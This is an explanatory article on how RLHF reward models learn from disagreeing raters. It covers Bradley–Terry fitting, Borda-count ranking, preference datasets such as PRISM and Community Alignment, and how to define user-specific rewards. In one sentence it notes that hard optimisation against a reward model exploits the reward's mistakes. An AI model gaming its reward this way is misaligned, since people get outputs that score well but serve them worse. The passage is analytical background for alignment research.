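# Learning user-specific reward models from raters who disagree, and how many raters it takes

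## How does a reward model learn from human choices, and what does it learn when people disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour rather than on a rule written in advance. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but struggle to define one, such as answering an open question helpfully. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. Developers today combine RLHF with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program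 can check, and use RLHF for what no program can check, such as tone, length and how much to explain.

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward or score, with higher numbers meaning better responses. Developers normally fit one reward model to the choices of everyone who supplied data, then use it to score responses for all users. This is called a shared reward model because it has no input for who is asking.

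The training data contains choices made by raters. Most users, the people the system is meant to serve, never rated anything. Lambert lists among the field's open questions how many people it takes to represent a population, and whether developers should treat disagreement between raters as noise or as a signal. The answers to both depend on what the fitting procedure does with conflicting choices.

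### From choices to scores

In each comparison, a rater reads a prompt with two responses and says which is better. The interface often offers a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or eight points with no tie, but developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before fitting a model. Many raters work for data vendors under written instructions covering priorities and corner cases. Their comparisons therefore mix their own views with their reading of the instructions, and nobody knows the proportions very well.

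The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the whole prompt and response into one number. To connect these numbers with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

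$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being chosen, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score for a prompt changes none of them, and a single reward score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

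The reward model is fitted by minimising the log-loss. For each comparison, this is $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so the loss is larger when that probability was lower. Suppose response A has a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if the rater chooses A and $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ if the rater chooses B.

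Training changes the scores in whatever direction lowers the total loss, and the slope of the loss determines how strongly each comparison pushes them. When A scores 0.8 higher than B, each choice of A pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.31, and each choice of B pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.69. If raters choose A in 69 of 100 comparisons of this pair, the pushes cancel ($69 \times 0.31 = 31 \times 0.69$) and the scores stay where they are. With any other split, the scores move until the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of raters who chose it.

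Developers can then use the fitted reward in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward only approximates what people want and hard optimisation exploits its mistakes. Best-of-n is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n responses to the prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO still contains an implicit reward difference, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it offers no more of a theory of whose preferences count than ordinary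 RLHF does.

### One score for many people

The pushes balance at 69 to 31 no matter who made the choices. A hundred raters might all lean mildly towards A, each picking it 69 times in 100, or 69 raters might always want A and 31 always want B. With the names removed, both populations produce the same data, and so the same gap of 0.8.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) express the general point as an equation in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. In a shared model, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is the average of each person's probability across the whole population. This average doesn't show how much people differ. In effect, the developers have trained the system to please one invented person whose tastes are the population's mean. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

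Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with averaging using a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can always give the majority's answer, which fails 49% of people every time, or it can sample the answers in proportion to their popularity, which fails everyone about half the time. Sampling spreads the failures across everyone but produces slightly more of them. Someone in the larger group gets the wrong answer 49% of the time and someone in the smaller group 51% of the time, which averages to 49.98% across the population, against 49% for always following the majority. More data would not help, because the 51% is already exact. The system could do better if it knew which group the user belongs to before choosing an answer.

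In practice a reward model may not even learn the average. When several raters judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, so a narrow split is recorded the same way as a unanimous verdict. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every rater's label, then recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. On one dataset, with four raters per pair, training on majority labels gave 0.79 for pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice and 0.66 for pairs that most raters had called a tie. Keeping all the labels lowered the figure for ties to 0.58, not far above the minimum possible value of 0.5. But it also lowered the figure for agreed pairs to 0.67, so the two kinds of pair remained hard to tell apart. Under both ways of training, the probability was about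 as high for pairs on which raters had split as for pairs on which they had agreed.

### What a shared reward ranks by

A shared reward ranks the majority's favourite first when there are only two responses, but it follows a different rule when there are three or more. Few developers would say they had chosen that rule.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how a reward model ranks responses when raters disagree. The paper defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. Its theorem states that the model's scores rank responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. In an election, Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.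 Here it amounts to a response's average win rate, which is how often people prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

The scores rank responses in the same order as their average win rates. Each response has one score but takes part in many comparisons, so the fit generally can't match every pair separately. But the pushes on each score balance at the best fit, so a response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed one. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every common opponent than one with a lower score, and a better than even chance against that lower-scoring response. Its average predicted win rate is therefore higher, and so is its observed one.

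A simplified version of an example in the same paper's appendix shows how far this can depart from what benefits people most on average. Suppose a technical question has three responses. Response a is an expert explanation that 60% of people find extremely useful and the other 40% cannot follow at all. Response b is a plain summary, and c is a vaguer summary that everyone likes a little less than b. Each person chooses whichever response is worth more to them.

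| Response | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Average worth | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (expert) | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| b (plain) | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| c (vague) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0 |

By average worth (average utility, in economics), the order is a, b, c, and a is worth twice as much as b. A majority also prefers a to b. Yet the shared reward ranks b first, because everyone prefers b to c while only 60% prefer a to c. The fitted scores imply that a would beat b 42% of the time, but 60% of people choose a. No set of three scores can reproduce all three pairwise results, and the fitted scores match each option's total wins but reverse the majority's preference between a and b.

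The position of a relative to b thus depends on c, a response that nobody ranks first. If the developers had collected only comparisons between a and b, a would have won by 60 to 40. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the same pattern with five people and three colours. Three of the five put blue first, but red collects seven pairwise wins to blue's six. Raters can also gain by lying under this rule. If the 60% in the table claimed to prefer c to b, b's win rate would fall to 0.40 and their favourite, a, would come out ahead.

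Someone could defend b as the outcome, since it leaves nobody with a useless answer, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count generally favours such consensus candidates. But the rule does not protect minorities as such. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, is a small nuisance to most of these customers and matters enormously to the rest. Most comparisons go against it, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. In both cases, Borda count replaces how much a person values a response with where it falls in that person's ranking, so the step from 3 to 10 in the table counts for no more than the step from 2 to 3. This discounts very strong preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues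 concede is sometimes a safeguard, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. The stronger objection is that using the log-loss brings in Borda count without anyone having weighed it against the alternatives.

A better formula can't recover average utility from the same anonymous choices either. Suppose a is worth 0 to everyone, while b is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. On average, b is better. If b is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, a is better on average. Each person chooses the same option in both cases, so the data are identical and any method must give the same answer.

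That argument depends on the assumption that people always choose what they value more. If they choose noisily, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the noise carries some information about strength of feeling, because a person who barely cares will choose less consistently. Gölz and colleagues analyse this milder case. They give each rater a personal Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, and write β for how sharply choices follow utility. They ask by what factor the average utility of the trained system can fall short of the best achievable. For RLHF with no penalty for leaving the starting model, the worst-case factor is between roughly β and the order of β². No method that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee a factor better than about β/2. When the language model has to stay near its starting point, as it does in practice, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially in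 β, and DPO does no better in their analysis. These are worst cases over every possible population, so they do not measure how much an ordinary product loses, but they do show that the noise recovers only part of the missing information. Many repeated choices from one known person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant, but nobody can sort unlabelled choices from many people by person.

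### Error, missing context and taste

The discussion so far has assumed that raters know what they want and have all the facts. In practice, they also disagree because of careless errors, missing context and differences of taste, and whether a reward model should be specialised to the user depends on which of these reasons are at work. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of how language researchers handle disagreement, draws the most important distinction here, between random variation, which is noise, and systematic variation, which a model can learn.

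Some disagreement comes from careless errors, as when a rater is tired, misreads a response or overlooks an invented fact that a colleague catches. The same rater might well choose differently the next day. A shared reward handles this kind of disagreement best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the variation around each response's average utility is independent across responses and has the same distribution for all of them, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Such errors therefore require more data but don't change the ranking. The result does not cover systematic mistakes. If raters tend to mistake fluent wrong answers for right ones, the reward model learns to score fluent wrong answers higher, and because the raters agree with one another, the data shows no sign of the problem.

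Disagreement comes from missing context when the raters would agree if they had the same information or purpose. Sometimes the prompt leaves out that context. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the system to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. One response introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths. The other acts as the server and shows a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request, so a rater has to guess which one the user meant.

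Sometimes a rater's choice depends on context that the reward model is not given. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some comparisons record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They had a language model relabel a random half of the data for the opposite purpose, so that the purpose could no longer be inferred from the prompt. They then trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts written to trick a language model into answering harmfully, where each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%, a compromise that no rater was asked to make. Knowing who the rater was would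 have fixed this only if each rater had labeled for a single purpose, so the remedy is to record the purpose of each comparison.

When raters are careful and fully informed, the disagreement that remains is a difference of taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. Zhang and colleagues use the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one response of 356 words and another of 53. Neither length is a mistake, and no further fact about necklaces would settle which is better. A person's taste also tends to stay the same from one topic to another. Someone who prefers the short answer about necklaces will probably prefer the short answer about hot pots too, so that person's earlier comparisons are evidence about later ones. A user-specific reward model,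 whose scores depend on the user as well as on the prompt and response, uses this regularity.

The causes of disagreement can overlap. Xu and Jurgens observe that people often resolve an ambiguous text according to who they are, so the same disagreement can reflect both missing context and personal difference. A physicist who prefers the technical explanation may like detail or may have the training to follow it. The distinction makes little difference to a model that learns from the physicist's choices, provided that the preference persists from one comparison to the next. Anonymous comparisons cannot show how often real disagreements persist in this way, because a 60 to 40 split looks the same whether it comes from tired raters, an ambiguous prompt or two groups with stable, opposing preferences.

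## How much do raters disagree, and how much of it is taste?

Finding stable tastes in data requires a record of who made each choice, and it helps if several people judged the same responses. Most early public preference datasets lack that record, the overlapping judgments, or both.

### Who rated, and what the datasets kept

Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF, a collection of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements released by Anthropic, for their experiment. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 169,352 comparisons in it from 115 raters, 28 of whom supplied most of the data. Each prompt went to a single rater, and the released data do not identify that rater. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of about the same size, has 28 raters and also omits which rater made each choice. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote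 between two models, has no stable user identifiers either, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X*.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to keep what these collections had dropped. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through an online platform for paid research participants. Each rater filled in a survey and then held about six conversations, some on any subject and others on the rater's values or on something controversial where they live. The rater wrote an opening prompt, saw responses from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation and gave two responses at every later turn. A pseudonymous code links each rating to a person. Unlike many raters at data vendors, these raters had no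 guidelines on what makes a response good.

Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected in 2025, has more raters, and each made more choices. Its 3,603 raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and were instructed to rely solely on personal opinion. On every turn, a rater picked the best of four responses. Raters wrote some of the opening prompts themselves, and others came from a fixed list, so that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

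| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Rounds of judging | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Responses per round | 2 | up to 4, then 2 | 4 |
| Median rounds per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| Rater identities kept | no | yes | yes |

A round here is one prompt with its candidate responses. Each Community Alignment round yields three comparisons, between the winner and each of the other responses. An opening round in PRISM yields up to six, because the rater scores four responses and any two scores can be compared. The median rater therefore supplies roughly 50 comparisons in PRISM and about 200 in Community Alignment. Both counts overstate how much information the rater provides, since comparisons from the same round share a prompt and often a response.

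PRISM can show that a rater consistently favours cautious answers, for example, but it can't give an agreement rate because no two people judged the same pair. In its survey, raters disagreed most about how important it is for a model to reflect their values, which they rated 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Average ratings for being factual, fluent or helpful were 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16.

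### Agreement with others and with oneself

Suppose a rater judges a pair of responses, forgets it, and judges it again. If rater $i$ chooses response A with probability $p_i$, the two answers match with probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$. Call the average of this over all raters $A_{\text{same}}$, and call the probability that two different raters match $A_{\text{diff}}$. A little algebra gives

$$A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{diff}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

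where the variance is taken across raters. The gap is zero when everyone has the same probability of choosing A, and it grows as people differ.

The two populations from the earlier example show why both numbers matter. In both, two different raters agree 57% of the time. Two answers from the same rater also agree 57% of the time if everyone picks A 69% of the time, but they always agree if 69 raters want A and 31 want B. If a dataset has several raters per pair but doesn't identify them, you can measure only the agreement between different raters.

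Researchers have measured the two kinds of agreement on different tasks and mostly in small samples, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports agreement between people who judged pairs of research ideas and could call ties. Two judges gave the same verdict 44% of the time (uncertainty range 30% to 58%) and picked opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one judge called a tie and the other did not. If the judges had been forced to choose, and those who saw ties had tossed a coin, they would have agreed at most about 67% of the time and picked opposite sides at least 33% of the time. Much of the disagreement in forced-choice data may therefore come from people with little or no preference.

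The closest thing to a proper test of whether raters agree with themselves is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want assistants to use remembered facts about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 57% to 79%, and the true uncertainty is wider because all the answers came from ten people. Participants were less consistent on choices they had first marked "slightly better", and the study later tested its models only on choices marked "much better". This removes a lot of noise, but also any mild tastes reflected in the discarded choices.

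A repeat rate also limits how well any model can predict a person's choices. If each judgement is a choice between two responses and the 68% figure is accurate, a perfect model of this person's taste would predict between 68% and 80% of their choices. The upper limit applies if every pair is equally hard, because the person would then pick their usual favourite 80% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). The lower limit applies if the person is certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. A user-specific reward model that scores 70% on such data might therefore already be close to the best possible accuracy.

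People are inconsistent even within a single sitting. In PRISM-X, 530 of the PRISM raters returned two years later, talked with four models side by side, and then both ranked and rated the four conversations. Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that the top-ranked model was also the top-rated one in 68.8% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. The correlation between the two orderings was 0.57, where 1 means identical, which implies that about 78% of pairs were in the same order in both, if ties are ignored. People's behaviour matched their stated preferences even less often. They said they preferred the model they spoke to first, or wrote most to, in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

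However, when the same researchers showed returning raters their own 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, 92% agreed that the descriptions still fitted. This suggests that their tastes stayed stable over two years, even as the share using language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. The evidence is weaker than it looks because it is easy to agree with one's own words, and the original PRISM study found only weak correlations between what raters said mattered and how they later scored responses.

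### Responses that are too alike

A comparison can only reveal a rater's taste if the two responses differ on something the rater cares about. If a religious rater and a secular rater both compare two secular answers to a question about grief, they will choose based on something else, such as length, or almost at random. The data will then show little of the difference between their tastes, and perhaps some random disagreement instead.

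Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how often this happens, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion study. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress physical and economic security, to self-expression. The researchers had 15,000 people in five countries choose among responses to everyday prompts. They had picked responses from both ends of a dimension and one from the middle. People's choices spread widely across both dimensions in every country. The researchers also collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, nearly all of them fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which covered only 41% of the human preference scores.

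Some of the spread in people's scores must be due to chance. Each person judged 20 of the 60 prompts, and 70% of the prompts concerned these dimensions, which leaves about seven choices per dimension if the prompts were split equally between the two. If everyone chose at random among the three positions, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey shows that people pick different answers when they can, but showing that each person chooses consistently would require checking whether their choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

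The narrow range of the models' answers is easier to establish. When the researchers drew four responses independently from one model, the set contained a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-minded answer 30% of the time, averaged over the models. When they instead asked the model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively-correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely in the set, and they used it to build Community Alignment.

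A further experiment isolated the effect on learning. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and replaced the human raters with a language model, GPT-4o, which always favoured whichever response better expressed a chosen value. This artificial rater was far more consistent than any person, so a failure to learn its taste would point to the candidate responses. After direct preference optimisation on a small Llama model, they measured how often the trained model beat the original at expressing traditional values:

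| Source of the candidate responses | Win rate for traditional values |
|---|---|
| One model, sampled independently | 49% |
| PRISM's original responses from 21 models | 56% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 81% |

The same GPT-4o judge supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, and it was correct on about 86% of hand-labelled pairs for this dimension. Its errors may shift the exact figures, but they can hardly explain a 25-point gap between candidate sets it judged in the same way. Changing one line of the prompt produced much more variety than using 21 models.

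PRISM has a milder version of the problem within each conversation. After the opening round, both responses come from the same model, and Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues report that these responses are more alike and receive closer scores. Only about six of the median rater's 19 rounds compare different models.

### Finding what people differ about

Social scientists chose the value dimensions above in advance, and raters may also disagree about things those dimensions leave out. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the dimensions from the data. It converts each response in a pair into a long vector of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracts one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. This limit tends to make each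 feature represent one recognisable contrast, such as formal against casual.

Each feature starts as an unlabeled number. A language model looks at five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description of how the responses differ. A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results track its values. They then run a logistic regression of raters' choices on the features, holding length constant. They call the ways a dataset's responses differ "measurable preferences" and the differences that predict raters' choices "expressed preferences". Finding measurable preferences requires no raters, so a team can check how varied a set of candidate responses is before paying anyone to judge it.

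The method gives up some accuracy for readability. Across seven datasets, excluding questions with a correct answer, the features reached an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model. (AUC measures how well predictions rank the cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The features also seem to match the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, where raters explained many of their choices, at least one active feature fitted the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

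Many of their findings are differences between datasets. Jokes and informality help a response on Reddit and hurt it in PRISM. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly dislike refusals, which lower a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, while HH-RLHF's raters mark down responses that go along with violent or illegal requests. The datasets differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so these contrasts can't be read directly as differences in taste. In Community Alignment, for example, stressing sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that the likely reason was that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions.

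To measure how raters differ, Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment rater a personal slope for each feature, which is how strongly the feature affects that rater's choices. They assumed that each feature's slopes follow a bell curve around the dataset's average and estimated its width. Raters differed most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. For a typical difference in formatting, a rater one standard deviation from the average has odds of choosing the paragraphs about 1.5 times higher or lower than the average rater's. Most raters prefer lists, but the model estimates that 18% prefer paragraphs, so two raters picked at random would want the same format about 70% of the time.

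These slopes also predict choices that were not used to fit them. The researchers fitted the average slopes on raters who had given few judgements, then used up to 16 conversations from each more active rater to estimate a personal slope for paragraphs against lists. This adjustment raised AUC on the rater's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small and comes from a single formatting habit, but random error would not have produced it, because such mistakes in one conversation do not predict choices in another. Part of the habit may come from the task rather than the rater's taste, because raters write many of their own prompts, and someone who keeps asking for letters will keep wanting prose. Comparing raters only on the prompts they share would remove that possibility.

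### A careless rater or a different taste

An older line of work starts from the assumption that every question has a right answer and that people who dissent from it are mistaken. Crowd-labelling models, of which the best known is the Dawid–Skene model from 1979, estimate the answers and each rater's reliability together. Raters who often agree with the emerging consensus gain weight, and the consensus shifts towards them. For comparisons, such a model can take the form

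$$P_i(y \succ y' \mid x) = \eta_i\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_i)\,\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

There is still one reward $r$ for everybody. The reliability $\eta_i$ is 1 for a rater who follows $r$ faithfully, one half for a rater who chooses at random, and 0 for a rater who always gets it backwards. A model of taste drops $\eta_i$ and gives each rater their own reward, $r_i$, so a rater who disagrees with the others can be right about what they want.

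The choice between them matters a great deal for raters in the minority. Suppose again that 69 raters always want the short answer and 31 always want the long one. A shared reward model sets the gap at 0.8, which still reflects a divided population. The crowd-labelling model can fit the same data by treating the 31 as unreliable. If $\eta_i$ is allowed to fall to zero, their choices are reversed and count as further votes for the short answer. If $\eta_i$ cannot fall below chance, it is set to 0.5 for these raters and their choices are ignored. In both cases the fitted gap grows without limit, and the population looks unanimous. Discounting the 31 this way is correct if they were not paying attention, but it is a bad mistake if they simply like detail.

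Repeat judgements help identify raters who choose at random, but they do not by themselves show how much of the disagreement is taste. If half the raters always choose A and the other half toss coins, people match themselves 75% of the time and each other 62.5% of the time. This 12.5-point gap appears even though nobody prefers B, because differences in care make $p_i$ vary, as differences in taste do. Carelessness moves a rater's probability towards one half, while an opposed taste moves it past one half. Evidence of opposed tastes therefore requires some people who reliably choose what most people reject. The estimated 18% who prefer paragraphs look like such a group.

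A rater who misread the buttons would disagree with the majority on every kind of comparison, but one who prefers paragraphs should still choose answers that address the question, as nearly everyone in Community Alignment does. A model with a single reliability per rater cannot describe someone who agrees with the majority on relevance and disagrees on format, while a model with personal slopes for relevance and format can. Fitting both models to part of each rater's choices and testing them on the rest would show which describes the raters better.

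Control questions also help, because they measure attention separately from taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, and some pairs were secretly identical. Raters gave these the top score in 46 of 48 cases. But when they saw ordinary pairs again in reverse order, they repeated their exact overall score in only 16 of 24 cases. Matching a score exactly on a five-point scale is harder than picking the same side twice, and these raters judged similarity rather than preference. Still, the result suggests that attentive raters can be inconsistent too, so discarding every inconsistent rater would remove some good ones.

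Ambiguous prompts need a different test because neither kind of model accounts for ambiguity in the prompt. The raters who disagreed could judge the responses again after the prompt's author explains what they meant. Any disagreement this removes came from missing context, and what remains among careful raters is more likely to be taste. Community Alignment allows an easier first check because its raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. On prompts with ten or more raters, those explanations may show whether raters interpreted the prompt the same way.

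## How is the problem of learning a reward for each user stated?

Barreto and colleagues' statement of the problem requires several choices from each person, all traceable to that person. It begins with how the data are produced.

### Drawing raters, then comparisons

Suppose a developer wants to serve a population of users. The developer picks a person from it at random to be a rater, then draws $n$ prompts of the kind this person would write and two responses to each. The rater chooses one response from each pair. These choices can be noisy, so for prompt $x$, rater $h$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x, h)$. Doing this for $m$ raters gives $mn$ comparisons.

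The prompts may depend on the rater, so a teacher's comparisons could be mostly about lesson plans. The scheme also assumes that raters are a random sample of the people the system will serve, but raters hired through a data vendor may well not be.

Standard learning theory assumes that data points are independent. Here, each rater's batch of comparisons is independent of the other batches, but comparisons within a batch are dependent because the same person made them. For example, a rater who has picked the shorter response four times in a row will probably pick the shorter one again. This dependence makes personalisation possible, because a rater's earlier choices help predict later ones. It also makes the data less informative about the population, since a thousand comparisons from ten raters reflect only ten people's tastes.

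The data need only one extra piece of information, a label such as "rater 57" on each comparison. The label doesn't have to identify anyone. It only has to show which choices came from the same person, and whoever collected the data knew that at the time. The reward can then depend on the person, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, h) = \sigma\big(r_h(x,y) - r_h(x,y')\big).$$

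*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a personalised reward in the same general way.

How to collect data depends on the goal. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) aims to rank AI models by their average utility to a population. Each sample consists of a user, a task and a pair of models, and the user makes the same comparison several times. The repeats help show how strongly the user prefers one model to the other. Learning one user's preferences, by contrast, requires choices on many different prompts, because the learned preferences have to apply to prompts the user hasn't written yet.

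### Raters in the data and users outside it

A user-specific reward model can succeed in two ways, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. Intra-user generalisation means predicting new choices by the raters in the training data. Inter-user generalisation means predicting the choices of anyone in the population, and since few people in a large population are raters, this is mostly a matter of predicting people the model has never met. If $\ell$ is the loss on a comparison, $H$ a randomly drawn person and $\hat{\mathcal H}$ the set of raters, the two goals are to minimise

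$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell \mid H \in \hat{\mathcal H}\big] \quad \text{(intra-user)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\ell] \quad \text{(inter-user)}.$$

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between "seen" and "unseen" users. Some theory covers only seen users. For example, *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses a system that learns while serving a fixed, finite set of returning users. Barreto and colleagues concentrate on inter-user generalisation, which matters more for a public product because most of its users never rated anything.

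They also write that a shared reward model achieves neither kind. That seems a little harsh, since a shared model does give predictions for new users, and these may be no worse than its predictions for raters. But it can't give different predictions for different people.

A model can't do much better for a new user unless it learns something about that person. Barreto and colleagues therefore divide the work into training and adaptation. Training uses the mn labelled comparisons to fit what all users share and the part specific to each rater. Adaptation fits only a new user's part, using n̂ comparisons from that user. They assume that n̂ is much smaller than n, because few people will judge hundreds of pairs before using a product. *PerSPL* (2026) also notes that a personalised model has to learn about each user from that user's limited feedback, whereas a shared model can pool everyone's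 judgements.

A fair test must also hold out some of the new user's comparisons from adaptation, or the model could score well by memorising them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each user's comparisons into a reference set, for inferring the user's taste, and a separate target set, for scoring.

### How much does it help to know the user?

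For a prompt with two responses, $y$ and $y'$, let $z$ be the probability that a particular person prefers $y$. Barreto and colleagues treat the choice between the responses as a game. A player picks one before a random user arrives, and wins if that user prefers it.

If the player has to pick before the user arrives, always picking $y$ wins with probability $\mathbb{E}[z]$, the population average, and always picking $y'$ wins with probability $1-\mathbb{E}[z]$. Alternating between them gives something in between, so the best possible success rate is the larger of the two. Now let the player see the user first and know that user's $z$. The player picks $y$ if $z$ is at least one half and $y'$ otherwise, and wins with probability $\max(z, 1-z)$. Averaging over users gives

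$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z,\,1-z)\big]}_{\text{pick after seeing the user}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[z],\,1-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)}_{\text{pick before seeing the user}}.$$

The inequality holds because $\max(z,1-z)$ is at least $z$ and at least $1-z$ for every person, so its average is at least as large as the average of either.

How much larger depends on how people differ. In a divided population, 51% of people might choose $y$ with probability 0.9 and 49% with probability 0.1. The average is $0.51 \times 0.9 + 0.49 \times 0.1 = 0.508$, the same as in an indifferent population where everyone chooses $y$ with probability 0.508.

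| | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing $y$ | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| Best success rate before seeing the user | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| Best success rate after seeing the user | 0.9 | 0.508 |
| Chance that a person repeats their own choice | 0.82 | 0.50 |

A shared reward model would give the two responses nearly equal scores, about 0.03 apart, in both populations. Knowing the user raises the success rate from 0.508 to 0.9 in the divided population but does not change it in the indifferent one.

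Since $\max(z,1-z)$ equals $\tfrac12 + |z-\tfrac12|$, the gain from knowing the user is

$$\mathbb{E}\big|z-\tfrac12\big| - \big|\mathbb{E}[z]-\tfrac12\big|.$$

This is zero whenever everyone is on the same side of one half, however much they differ. In the earlier example, where half the raters always choose A and the rest toss coins, the player should pick A for everybody and wins 75% of the time, with or without seeing the user. Barreto and colleagues object that a shared model ignores the variance of $z$ across people. The objection is correct, but variance alone doesn't make personalisation useful for this choice, because some people also have to prefer the response that most people reject.

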